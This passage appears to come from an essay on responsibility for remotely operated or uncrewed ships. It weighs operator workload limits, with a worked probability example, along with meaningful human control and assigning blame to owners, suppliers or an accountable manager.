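Limiting the number of ships per operator would increase the operator's ability to deal with each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ship calls for help once every 12 hours on average, at random, and each call takes 15 minutes. The chance that at least one other ship calls while the operator is busy is

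1 − e^(−(n − 1) × 0.25/12)

where n is the number of ships. With eight ships the chance is about 14%, and with three it is about 4%. Eight ships also make more calls in total, so such overlaps would happen about twice a day, compared with once every four days for three ships. Fog or a storm could affect several ships at once and make overlaps more common.

Under the lower limit, a company with 24 ships would need eight operators on duty instead of three. A fixed limit is also crude, because three ships in a busy strait may need more attention than eight in mid-ocean. And a lower limit doesn't help with a misreading that no operator could detect from the information on the screen.

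A stricter remedy is to keep a qualified person closely involved in every ethically important decision. Albrecht and colleagues call this meaningful human control and regard it as the only solution so far to the responsibility gap. But it gives up much of the benefit of automation, because the system has to wait while the operator studies each decision. If the operator hurries to keep up, the control is no longer meaningful. Albrecht and colleagues therefore accept looser oversight where the risk is demonstrably low and there are no special ethical concerns.

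Moving blame to the owner or supplier would put it closer to the people who can test the software, buy better cameras and hire more operators. The risk is that officers might become less careful, so they should still answer for what they could reasonably have noticed. Another objection is that owners can usually cap their liability, a right that *Pushing the limits* (Carey, 2024) describes as centuries old. A supplier that expects more blame may raise its prices or restrict where customers can use the software.

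Blaming "the company" is also vague, since each department can blame another. Macfarlane suggests borrowing aviation's accountable manager, a named person who answers to the regulator wherever an incident happens. This could work well for a ship without a master on board if the manager can change the staffing, pay for better sensors and take unreliable software out of service. Blaming a manager without those powers would be no fairer than blaming the operator.
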